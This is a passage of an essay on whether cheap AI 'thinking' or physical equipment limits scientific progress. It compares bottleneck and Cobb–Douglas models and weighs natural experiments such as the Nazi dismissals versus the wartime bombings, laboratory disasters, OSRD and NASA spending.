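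Jones thinks superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because thinking is nearly all of the work, but he expects modest gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work. He suggests using AI benchmarks to measure the share of tasks AI can do in each field. PaperBench, for example, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI could do 21% of that work when Jones wrote in 2025, and the figure is probably much higher now.

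### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones bases his value of −1 on *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), which he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a similar formula separately to each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates of θ appear to be below 0 in every field, and the median is about −1. As Jones notes, the study relied on differences between people, not between machines. It is good evidence that weaker team members hold back stronger ones, but not that a slow instrument holds back a strong team to the same degree. The argument about thinking and equipment depends on the second claim.

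He also argues from cases where one failure ruins everything. A rocket with a thousand perfect parts and no engine won't fly, and an AI that gets 98% on an exam may still ruin a project with the other 2%. These cases are a good reason to think that θ is no higher than 0. But a missing engine is just as fatal when θ is exactly 0, where there is no ceiling on what extra intelligence can achieve. The examples therefore don't distinguish θ = 0 from θ = −1, and most of the dispute is over that difference.

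Jones points out that some research machines have already improved enormously without a matching improvement in progress. The matrix calculation for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. In an April 2026 talk, which the San Francisco Fed published as *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), he added that the computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled.

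This is strong evidence against a θ near 1, because the vast improvement in one task would then have raised overall productivity much more. It is weaker evidence for a ceiling. If ideas have been getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, computers may have contributed a great deal just by keeping progress from slowing further. A tripling is also compatible with steady returns that never run out. If productivity were proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.028, a 10^17-fold increase in computing power would triple productivity, and further increases would keep raising it.

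Slow tasks hold back the rest of the economy as well as research. Activities that improve quickly become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, so overall growth comes to depend on activities that improve slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. For example, combine harvesters made corn so cheap that farming shrank as a share of output, while people spend more at restaurants, which still need cooks and waiters, than on computers.

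Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which AI first has to overcome the slow tasks within a research field, and its discoveries then enter an economy where the slowest industries count most. If half the economy became ten times as productive and the other half stayed the same, overall productivity would rise to only 1.8 times its old level under a harmonic average. Health works in a similar way, because someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. The problem also persists in growth models despite past gains from automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises one by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks that improve slowly still restrain growth.

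### Spending the saved salaries on equipment

To illustrate with round numbers how much intelligence and equipment would each add, suppose that thinking accounts for 70% of the cost of research and research capital (laboratories, instruments, materials and computers) accounts for the other 30%. With θ at −1 and a well-divided budget, a 100-day project takes 70 days of thinking and 30 days of work with equipment. Now suppose AI makes thinking instantaneous and free.

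If the laboratory keeps the equipment it has, the project takes 30 days, and progress is

100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 times as fast.

The laboratory no longer needs to pay for thinking, so it can spend the saved salaries on equipment. Equipment spending rises from 30% of the budget to 100%, which buys 3.3 times as much if prices stay constant. The 30 days shrink to 9, and progress is

100 ÷ 9 ≈ 11 times as fast.

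If society then doubles the research budget, the laboratory can buy twice as much equipment again. The project takes four and a half days, and progress is

100 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 22 times as fast.

Before AI, doubling the budget would have doubled the society's progress. With AI, the same doubling adds 11 times as much progress as it would have before. Cheap intelligence therefore raises the opportunity cost of consumption, because a dollar spent on a car could now have bought 11 times as much progress. In this example, progress depends more on allocation as thinking gets cheaper, and once thinking is free, it depends entirely on how much equipment society provides.

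At present, though, staff limit the example project more than equipment does. If equipment became free and unlimited while the staff stayed the same, the project would still take 70 days. Progress would be 1.4 times as fast, or 2.0 times if the laboratory spent the saved equipment money on more staff. Jones derives a general rule for small changes: a 1% improvement in an input speeds up progress by 1% times that input's share of spending. Here, 1% better thinking adds 0.7% and 1% better equipment adds 0.3%. This counts against the claim that minds are not currently scarce, as long as laboratories divide their money sensibly. Where grant rules stop them from buying the instruments they need most, spending shares are a poor guide to which input is scarcer.

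The result depends heavily on the assumption that equipment prices stay constant. Jones defends this by noting that research is only about 3% of the economy, which is reasonable for electricity or glassware but less so for specialised instruments that only a few firms make. If the price of equipment doubled, moving the salaries would make progress 5.6 times as fast instead of 11. The example also treats all salaries as payment for thinking, although technicians and many scientists spend much of their time on physical work. If thinking were only half of the cost, the three results would be 2, 4 and 8. AI also costs money because it needs compute.

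The value of θ matters even more. Economists often express it as the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − θ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The next table repeats the example, with unlimited free thinking and a 70% share, for different values of θ.

| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Progress with the same equipment | Progress with salaries moved into equipment |
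|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.8 times | 6.1 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 11 times | 37 times |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | about 120 times | about 410 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

### A formula with no ceiling

The case where θ is 0 is called the Cobb–Douglas form, and economists use it widely because it is simple. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use it to check their argument that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They write research effort as

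C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is cognitive labour, the thinking part of research whether people or AI do it, and P is physical labour and equipment. The exponent of 0.7 is the share of salaries in American research spending. With P fixed, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by 1,000^0.7, or about 126. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for duplicated work by raising research effort to the power of 0.75, which leaves progress about 38 times as fast.

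The next table compares this formula with the harmonic average. Both start from a 70% share for thinking, keep equipment fixed, and leave out the allowance for duplication.

| Increase in thinking | Harmonic average (θ = −1) | Cobb–Douglas (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 5.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 times | 126 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.3 times | about 16,000 times |

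The two formulas give nearly the same result for a doubling, so it is hard to tell which fits better from data on ordinary changes in staff numbers. They give very different results for the increases that AI might bring, which is why people can agree about how research works today and still disagree sharply about AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do account for physical limits. In their formula, a tenfold speed-up in progress takes about 80 times as much thinking when equipment is fixed, compared with about 21 times when they ignore equipment. To be cautious, they assume that a century of progress in a decade would need a 10,000-fold increase in research effort by AI, rather than the 1,000-fold increase in their simpler model. In their conservative scenario, this effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. That is more than enough if Cobb–Douglas is right.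 But if θ is −1, no increase would be enough without more equipment, because a thousandfold and a ten-million-fold increase both give the same result, 3.3.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable formula, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. In this formula, AI researchers first do the work that can proceed in parallel, until almost nothing is left except waiting for experiments that must follow one another. Progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort. It still has no ceiling, but a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds it up only about 13 times. That figure leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this formula.

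Spending patterns could help show which formula is closer to the truth. With Cobb–Douglas, thinking keeps its 70% share of the budget however cheap it becomes, because laboratories buy proportionally more of it. With θ at −1, a hundredfold fall in the price of thinking would reduce its share to about 19%, and most of the money would move to equipment, as in Baumol's cost disease. Economists have begun to look for such patterns inside AI companies, where computing power is a research input. Two recent papers model different bottlenecks in AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the tasks are complements and AI never takes over all of them, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of human labour, compute and data.

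### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They borrow the word "effector" from robotics and neuroscience for anything that acts physically on the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence lets people use effectors with less waste. Once no waste is left, more intelligence adds nothing, and only more or better effectors can raise output. They call this intelligence saturation.

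Kording and Marinescu's model combines a physical sector and an intelligence sector with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. In one simulation, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years and the quantity of AI doubles every six months, while the supply of workers and physical capital stays fixed. Wages rise quickly and then level off because output approaches a ceiling. When the elasticity is raised to 1.33, the ceiling disappears and more AI keeps raising output and wages in the long run.

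They borrowed the elasticity that produces saturation, 0.6, from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, because nobody has estimated it directly. They chose the weight of the physical sector, 0.2, for illustration. If both sectors start at 1, this weight limits output to about 11 times its initial level. They also try weights of 0.1 and 0.35, which give limits of about 32 and 5 times. The model can therefore be used to show how saturation would work, but not to estimate how near it is.

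Kording and Marinescu's evidence is also indirect. Information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, far less than the improvement in computers might suggest. In surveys from late 2024, generative AI saved American workers 1.4% of their time on average. Saturation would explain both figures, but so would slow adoption, and AI has improved a lot since those surveys. They also cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen, but this could equally be because the problems have become harder.

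In practice, the physical side of the economy grows too. American capital input rose 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. If extra intelligence stopped adding to output, growth would settle at roughly the pace at which society added physical capital and labour, and investment would become the main way to speed up growth. Kording and Marinescu suggest subsidising physical capital, though mainly to support the wages of people AI pushes out of office work.

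### Simulations and cheaper equipment

All these ceilings depend on the list of physical tasks staying the same, but critics of bottleneck models argue that AI would shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many experiments in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics. They also expect AI to get more out of old data, and to put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most useful experiments. High returns would attract money for more equipment, and robots could eventually run it.

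Suppose that simulation replaces half of the work that needs equipment in the 100-day project. With unlimited thinking, the project then takes 15 days instead of 30, so progress is 6.7 times as fast with the same equipment. If the remaining physical tasks also receive the whole budget, up from 15%, progress is 44 times as fast, compared with 11 times when all the experiments are still necessary. If simulation replaces 90% of the work that needs equipment, the 44 rises to about 1,100. Changing which tasks are necessary can therefore speed up progress far more than any improvement in thinking about a fixed list of tasks.

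Cheaper equipment has a smaller but still large effect. Halving its price has the same effect as doubling the budget, so progress would be 22 times as fast instead of 11. Similarly, learning twice as much from each experiment is like running twice as many. If *Think Twice* were right that ten experiments could replace a thousand, progress would be more than 300 times as fast even without any new equipment. But as Kording and Marinescu argue, intelligence can remove only the waste that exists, and nobody has measured how much of today's experimental work is wasted.

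AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known example of a computer replacing laboratory work. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. Jones uses AlphaFold to illustrate bottlenecks. Finding a protein's shape is only one step in designing a drug, and many later steps are experimental. If finding the shape took 5 of a project's 100 days, eliminating that step would shorten the project by only 5%.

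Both descriptions are accurate. AlphaFold shows that a task can move from the laboratory to the computer very quickly, but simulation has to replace many tasks in a field before the field speeds up much. Simulation may also create new physical work. Jones said in a talk at the San Francisco Fed that GNoME, another DeepMind program, learned from the known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. Somebody still has to make those materials and find out which are useful. Jones credits the economist Bronwyn Hall with a similar point about particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work.

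Robots that build more robots and factories would ease the shortage of equipment most directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a simple case in which automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years. If 75% of them build factories and the rest make consumer goods, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. That share depends on how much society chooses to consume. If only 25% built factories, doubling would take more than six years, no matter how intelligent the machines running them were.

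## Natural experiments that destroyed either staff or equipment

The bottleneck models depend on how much output a laboratory loses when it has fewer people or less equipment. Ordinary records can't show this, because able scientists choose well-equipped departments and then attract more money for equipment. Wars and accidents can remove either staff or equipment and leave the other, much as a random trial would, but they often damage both. Ganguli and Waldinger estimate in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. But by then about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing from foreign institutions, and 22% of the top universities had suffered physical damage, so the overall decline doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

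### The dismissals and the bombings

Germany in the 1930s and 1940s comes much closer to a clean test. In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared two losses that hit German and Austrian science departments about ten years apart. In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants, including university scientists, who had a Jewish grandparent or opposed the regime. By 1940 the universities had lost 15% of their physicists, 14% of their chemists and 19% of their mathematicians. Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings, mostly in 1944 and 1945.

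The losses of staff and equipment were not strictly random, but they depended little on where a department's research was heading. Heidelberg, for example, lost 60% of its mathematicians and none of its physicists. Universities never appeared on the Allies' target lists, according to *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012), the longer working-paper version. In 1941 only about a fifth of bombers got within five miles of their destination, and one raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other cities. Accuracy improved later, but crews still could not target a particular department.

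Some universities lost scientists and others lost buildings. Göttingen lost 21 of its 53 physicists, chemists and mathematicians but none of its science buildings. Münster lost no scientists in these subjects, but bombs destroyed all its physics and chemistry buildings and three quarters of its mathematics buildings.

Waldinger used a directory of scholars to list the staff of 105 departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. He took most of the names of dismissed staff from a list that a relief organisation had compiled to help them find work abroad. He got the data on damage to buildings from university archives, which held detailed reports that bombed institutes had written because they needed money to rebuild.

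He measured each department's output by counting the papers its staff published in leading journals over about five years around each date. To make subjects comparable, he expressed the totals in standard deviations, a measure of how far departments in a subject typically lie from the average. He compared each department's change over time with the change in departments that had lost fewer people or buildings.

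### What each loss did to output

Losing 10% of the staff, about one scientist in an average department, cut output by 0.2 standard deviations. Output was still lower in 1980, almost 50 years after most of the dismissals. Losing 10% of the buildings cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations in 1950, and the gap had closed by 1961. By 1970 bombed departments were doing slightly better than others, although the difference is statistically uncertain. This may be because they had rebuilt to a higher standard.

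Departments that lost their scientists but kept their laboratories fell behind for decades. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence hardly matters. They are also weaker evidence against the idea that Germany had plenty of scientific talent at the time.

The ratio of four to one is less certain than the difference in how long the losses lasted. Waldinger's first post-war observation is for 1950, five years after the bombing stopped, so his data miss the worst of the disruption. Errors in the damage records also tend to understate the effect of bombing. When he corrected for them using a second set of records, a 10% loss of buildings cut output by 0.13 standard deviations in 1950 and 0.11 in 1961, with full recovery by 1970. Universities could also move scientists from a ruined building into an intact one. Averaging the damage across all of a university's science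 buildings gave a loss of 0.11 standard deviations in 1950. On these figures, losing staff reduced output about one and a half to two times as much as losing buildings, which is close to the ratio of 2.3 implied by the earlier example, in which thinking took 70% of research spending and equipment 30%.

It is also unclear how much of the damage came from lost equipment. Waldinger found no difference between subjects in the effect of bombing, even though chemists rely more on equipment than mathematicians do. Splitting the data into three subjects leaves small samples, which may hide a real difference. If there is no real difference, the bombing figure may largely reflect general disruption and burnt libraries, which affect everyone.

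Departments that lost both scientists and buildings did slightly worse in 1950 than the two separate losses would predict. Waldinger takes this as a sign that people and buildings are complements to a minor degree, but if they were complements, losing both should do less damage than the two separate losses added together, because a smaller staff has less use for the missing equipment. For example, if output is a harmonic average of two equally important inputs, losing 10% of one reduces output by 5.3%, while losing 10% of both reduces it by 10%, a little less than twice as much. The extra loss in the 1950 data was tiny, and it disappeared when Waldinger weighted papers by their citations.

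### Why the loss of staff lasted

The dismissed scientists were unusually good. The 15% of physicists who lost their posts had written 24% of their subject's papers in leading journals in the years before 1933, and those papers received 64% of the citations. Eleven of the dismissed had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. Losing a scientist in the top 5% cut a department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, several times the effect of an average dismissal. Dismissing 10% of the staff therefore removed well over 10% of the thinking ability, so the result is a poor guide to what 10% more researchers of ordinary ability would add.

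The colleagues who stayed behind published no less than before, even when they had lost eminent co-workers. Departments with dismissals remained smaller until 1970, but they still published less in 1980, when they had returned to normal size, so a shortage of staff was not the main problem. Waldinger traces much of the lasting damage to recruitment. Each dismissal lowered the average quality of later hires by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, and the effect persisted until 1980. Before 1933, the mathematician David Hilbert had helped bring the physicist Max Born to Göttingen, and Born had used his influence to bring in James Franck. Göttingen lost both physicists in 1933, and they could no longer help it attract others like them. German universities also often hired their own former doctoral students, so a decline in the quality of those students lowered the quality of later staff.

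The policy itself may also have put off good recruits. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on a Progress Forum essay, also called *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. If the same scientists had died of a disease, the departments might have recovered sooner. Hostility that affected all German universities equally can't explain why some departments did worse than others. But the departments with the most dismissals may have gained the worst reputations, and Waldinger's comparison can't separate that effect from the loss of talent.

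### Fires, floods and sabotage in modern laboratories

Few departments in the 1940s depended on equipment like that in a present-day biology laboratory. For more recent evidence, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, searched news archives and accident records for disasters that struck laboratories between 1980 and 2012, including fires, floods, technical failures and attacks by animal-rights activists. To isolate the loss of equipment, they excluded events with human casualties and those apparently caused by the scientists' own carelessness. That left 102 events, which damaged the laboratories of 244 laboratory heads. They matched each laboratory head with a scientist at another institution who had a similar field, career and publication record, and compared the two for up to 20 years after the disaster.

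The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers than their matches, or 18% fewer when Baruffaldi and Gaessler gave more weight to papers in influential journals. They never caught up. The next table uses the weighted measure.

| Laboratory heads | Change in research output |
|---|---|
| All affected | −18% |
| Damage under $100,000 | −8%, not statistically clear |
| Damage of $100,000 to $1 million | −20% |
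| Damage of $1 million to $10 million | −26% |
| Lost only generic equipment | −6%, not statistically clear |
| Lost some specialised equipment | −24% |
| Lost specialised equipment, newer laboratory | −33% |
| Lost specialised equipment, older laboratory | −16% |

Scientists in the same departments whose own laboratories were undamaged showed no decline, so the cause was probably not a wider problem at the institution. Stress is also an unlikely explanation, because the affected scientists published 18% fewer papers as last author but no fewer as first author. In most sciences, the first author does most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory.

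The type of equipment mattered most. Generic equipment means laboratory space and anything scientists can buy, such as incubators and sequencing machines. Insurance can pay for new incubators within months. Specialised equipment is what scientists make for their own research, including home-built instruments, specially bred animals and collections of samples. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 did about $4 million of damage, but one of the scientists thought the worst loss was genetic strains, which had taken 14 years to develop and could not be bought.

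Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain the lasting loss with a small model, in which a scientist's output on a topic is

(1 − i) × A × K^β

Here i is the share of time the scientist spends building specialised equipment, K is the stock of that equipment, A is how productive the topic still is, and β is how much the equipment matters. The stock grows by i × G a year, where G is the generic equipment available. Scientists therefore do best to build first and publish later. After a fire they have to start building again, but with older generic equipment and fewer working years left, so they never reach the level they would have without the fire.

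In the model, output can also recover after equipment is lost. As a topic runs out of good questions, A falls, but a scientist with a large stock of equipment for it has reason to stay. Losing the equipment makes moving to a better topic more attractive. In line with this, scientists in older laboratories who lost specialised equipment changed topics more often and recovered some of their output. Baruffaldi and Gaessler caution that the heads of older laboratories may also have more seniority, money and collaborators.

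Some laboratories even gained from a disaster. Among the oldest third, those that lost only off-the-shelf equipment produced about 63% more afterwards than their matches, perhaps because they got newer equipment. One scientist reported that all of the group's old equipment had been replaced with new. This subset probably contains no more than a few dozen people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the gain suggests that some able scientists had been working with outdated equipment that money could have replaced at any time, as we would expect if allocation were limiting their research.

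The results for specialised equipment support the view that intelligence and resources are complements. The affected scientists kept their abilities, and many received compensation, yet for up to 20 years their intelligence did not make up for what they had lost. More money might not have solved the problem, because research equipment can itself take years of skilled scientific work to produce, as did a strain of fruit flies bred over 14 years. Baruffaldi and Gaessler doubt that larger grants alone would produce much more of this equipment. They recommend longer grants and more sharing of the equipment scientists build.

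### Why bombed departments recovered

Departments recovered from bombing within about 15 to 25 years, while laboratory heads had not recovered from fires and floods after 20. The two findings are compatible, partly because Waldinger followed departments and Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individuals. A department recovers when it puts up a new building and hires someone new, even if the professor who lost a laboratory never recovers. The losses also differed, because Waldinger measured damage to buildings, which are generic, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler also found little lasting harm from generic losses. Many German departments had moved equipment to safer towns before the raids, although bombs sometimes destroyed it there too.

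Research equipment was also much cheaper then. According to the Progress Forum essay, the University of Cologne claimed about $300,000 in 2011 dollars for severe damage to its Chemical Institute and a little over $800,000 for its Institute of Applied Physics. A single modern instrument can cost more than that. In *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact*, a short article on his findings, Waldinger (2012) concludes that brains mattered more than buildings in this period, but warns that science has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators.

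Recovery also depended on a decision to rebuild, without which the damage might have lasted much longer. Waldinger stresses that his results don't mean physical capital is irrelevant, because the departments that bombs had destroyed received reconstruction money. The universities of Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hanover also required their students to put in up to 1,000 hours of reconstruction work. Bombs had destroyed nearly a fifth of the homes in what became West Germany, so the bricks and labour used for laboratories were badly needed for housing too. Most universities finished rebuilding by the end of the 1950s, about when the bombed departments caught up. Their quick recovery is evidence that a society can replace research buildings if it is willing to pay for them.

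Replacing the scientists was harder. After 1945 Germany lost the territory of three universities, and most of their scientists moved to universities in what remained of the country. The departments that had dismissed people could have hired the best of these arrivals. They eventually filled their posts, but with weaker scientists than those they had lost. Top scientists were therefore much scarcer than the number of qualified applicants would suggest.

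### What a department loses and what society loses

Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by 9,576 papers between 1933 and 1980, or a third. He puts the loss from the bombings at 1,028 papers between 1944 and 1980, or 5.7%. The claim that the dismissals did nine times as much harm to German science as the bombs comes from comparing these two totals.

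For science as a whole the ratio is probably much lower. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and found posts at foreign universities, chiefly in the United States, Britain, Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland. Most of the small minority who stayed died in concentration camps or took their own lives. The dismissed scientists published 1,181 papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980. Germany lost the work they did abroad, but science as a whole still benefited from it, whereas a burnt-out laboratory produces nothing for any country.

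Much of the rest of the 9,576 comes from weaker hiring, which may also have shifted output between departments. A promising physicist who avoided Göttingen because Born had gone presumably worked somewhere else. If that was another German university, output fell at one department and rose at the other, so comparing the two counts the move twice. Even Germany's loss may therefore be smaller than the estimate.

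When a leading scientist dies, nobody else gains a colleague, so deaths give a better idea of what a field loses. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied fields in the life sciences after the early death of an eminent researcher. The researcher's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published markedly more and drew on different earlier work. This partly supports the view that intelligence is not the scarce resource, at least within a single field, because other able people were ready to enter. But they presumably left other problems to do so, and a count of papers in the field they joined does not measure the loss to their previous work.

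## Natural experiments in which public research money rose or fell

Legislatures change research budgets far more often than bombs or fires destroy laboratories, and budget changes are a more direct test of whether spending choices determine the pace of progress. But a government may give more to a field because it already looks promising, or cut research because the economy is weak. A useful study therefore needs a budget change with some other cause, such as a war or the launch of a Soviet satellite.

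### The wartime research office

Before the Second World War, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. A year later it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). By the end of the war OSRD had signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the peak, the government paid for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent years. OSRD funded radar, mass-produced penicillin, early computing and the early atomic research that became the Manhattan Project.

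Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, studied patenting after the war in the places where OSRD had spent most. They sorted American patents from 1930 to 1970 into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, and compared clusters by the share of their 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. OSRD chose projects for their immediate military use, not their commercial potential, and clusters with high and low shares had grown at about the same rate before 1940. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents a year by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By then the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents than clusters with no OSRD money.

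The most extreme case is Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT and the centre of radar research. Its communications patents rose almost 30-fold during the war and fell to roughly their prewar level when the contracts ended. By 1965 they had climbed to more than ten times that level.

Surprisingly, the gains kept growing for 25 years after the money stopped. Gross and Sampat found that new firms started up in the clusters and existing ones moved in. They attribute the growth to agglomeration, the tendency of firms and skilled workers in one field to become more productive when they gather in one place, which then attracts more of them. Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions don't explain the growth, and neither do patents from firms that had worked for OSRD. Postwar government research money doesn't appear to explain it either, since clusters that received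 little grew about as much as those that received a lot.

But if firms move, some of the gain is only a transfer, and comparing clusters counts each move twice, as with the scientists who moved between German departments. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their method measures the gaps between clusters. They also found that patenting declined in the clusters with the least OSRD funding, which suggests that some invention moved.

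In the quarter of technologies with the most OSRD funding, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970. Moves between American counties can't explain that difference, but inventors switching from other technologies into electronics could. The evidence that OSRD changed what Americans invented is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them invent more. Patents are also an uncertain measure of progress, since patents per research dollar have risen in recent decades without faster growth in productivity. Electrical industries with local OSRD research also employed about 90% more people in 1980 than those without it, but this evidence is less reliable because there are no comparable pre-war figures.

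When OSRD decided which projects to support, it had to ration research talent more than funds. By the autumn of 1941, before the United States had entered the war, its projects already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. It put its main radar laboratory at MIT partly because a handful of scientists there had worked with microwaves. All of the lasting gains came from the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and money had no visible long-run effect where there had been little inventive activity. This is good evidence that money and talent are complements. It also counts against the claim that talent is never the scarce input, because a government willing to pay almost anything soon ran short of physicists.

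The war also changed much more than the research budget. Eminent scientists dropped their own research to work on problems the military had chosen. One OSRD office helped get its devices into production and another helped get them onto the battlefield, so successful inventions had a ready user. An equal sum in peacetime would not have brought these changes. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, argue that parts of OSRD's approach remain useful in emergencies, but they warn against generalising from the war to other settings. No one knows what the scientists would have discovered if they had continued their own research.

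### The space race

The space programme brought a similarly ambitious increase in public research money in peacetime. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). At 2021 prices, NASA's budget grew from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966. In the mid-1960s NASA received over 0.7% of GDP, about as much as a society would free by moving 1% of household consumption into research, as in the earlier example. Employment at NASA's contractors rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

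NASA looked for firms that were already good at what it needed, and those firms might have grown anyway. To deal with this, Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies that space flight required, independent of NASA's own choices. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find which industries in which counties had worked on them before the space race began. They then compared the growth of those local industries from 1947 to 1992 with that of industries and counties without this head start. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the space race.

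Kantor's *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that the favoured industries grew by 35% to 50% in employment, output and capital. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The favoured firms grew without becoming noticeably more productive, and the effects were not much bigger by the early 1990s than in the 1960s.

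A fiscal multiplier is the extra output that results from each dollar of government spending. Kantor and Whalley's multiplier for the space race is about 0.3, below the usual 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general, according to a summary from Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The estimate is sensitive to the method, since the working paper had a multiplier of 1.6, close to the 1.8 to 2.0 that it quoted for other spending. In both versions, the multiplier for space spending was no higher than for other government spending. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, described the economic effects as only modest.

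A comparison between places can also miss gains that spread everywhere. If a NASA contractor publishes a better way to weld aluminium and every factory in the country adopts it, both groups of counties improve equally and the comparison shows no effect. The study covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out benefits such as better weather forecasts for farmers from satellites. Kantor and Whalley also counted only contractors' work, not research at universities or NASA's own centres. For these reasons, they regard their estimate of spillovers as a lower bound.

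Kantor's explanation is that the programme combined existing ideas and sped up their development, without adding much new knowledge. The United States landed people on the moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, so money can greatly speed up progress towards a particular target when the underlying science is ready. But the study gives no reason to expect other technologies to speed up too, and some of the talent came from elsewhere, as inventors moved to the counties where the space work was.

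### Productivity in the whole economy

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied national productivity instead of counties to capture gains that spread across the country. They found 257 large changes in the budgets of the five federal agencies that fund most public research, from 1947 to 2019. They read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to learn why each one happened. They excluded 46 that were reactions to the state of the economy, such as the extra medical research money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as reducing deaths from cancer or matching Soviet missiles.

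Fieldhouse and Mertens compared productivity after each change with what they expected from earlier trends, rather than with a usual comparison group. They allowed for business research, stock prices and several other influences. They measured government research as a stock, which is total past spending minus a deduction for knowledge that has gone out of date. When a rise in non-defence budgets increased this stock by 1%, productivity did not change for several years. It then rose gradually and was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. Patents, technical publications, science doctorates and the number of researchers also increased.

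Part of the 0.2% came with new schools, roads and power systems, which state and local governments built in the same years. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the direct effect of a 1% larger stock at about 0.11%. The stock has averaged 6.6% of GDP since the war, so adding 1% to it costs about 0.066% of one year's GDP, and

0.11 ÷ 0.066 ≈ 1.7

An extra dollar in the stock therefore raises output by roughly $1.70 a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates of the return, from several methods, range from 140% to 210% a year, several times the 30% that studies of industries typically find. They attribute at least a fifth of post-war productivity growth in American business to non-defence public research and conclude that the government greatly underfunds it.

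This is the most favourable estimate of what spending choices can do, and it depends on one country's history. Public research and productivity both grew quickly until the late 1960s and then slowed, so the estimate could include the effects of anything else that followed the same pattern. The new schools and roads are a possible warning sign. Federal research money might have indirectly encouraged that investment, or the same optimistic decades might have produced all three. Fieldhouse and Mertens carefully controlled for such trends, but they note that estimates over such long periods tend to look more certain than they are.

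The result is also hard to reconcile with the study of the space race, because NASA accounts for most of the dollars in these non-defence increases. Both can be right if the benefits of space research spread so widely that local comparisons miss them. Alternatively, growth attributed to research in the national figures may have had other causes. We can't tell which explanation is correct from an experiment on a whole country, because there is no second country to compare it with.

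Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that defence research produced a lasting productivity gain within 15 years. Much defence research is secret, and most of the extra money pays for weapons development rather than basic research. The benefits may also take longer to appear, and the OSRD clusters were still pulling ahead 25 years after the war.

### The withdrawal of military money in the 1970s

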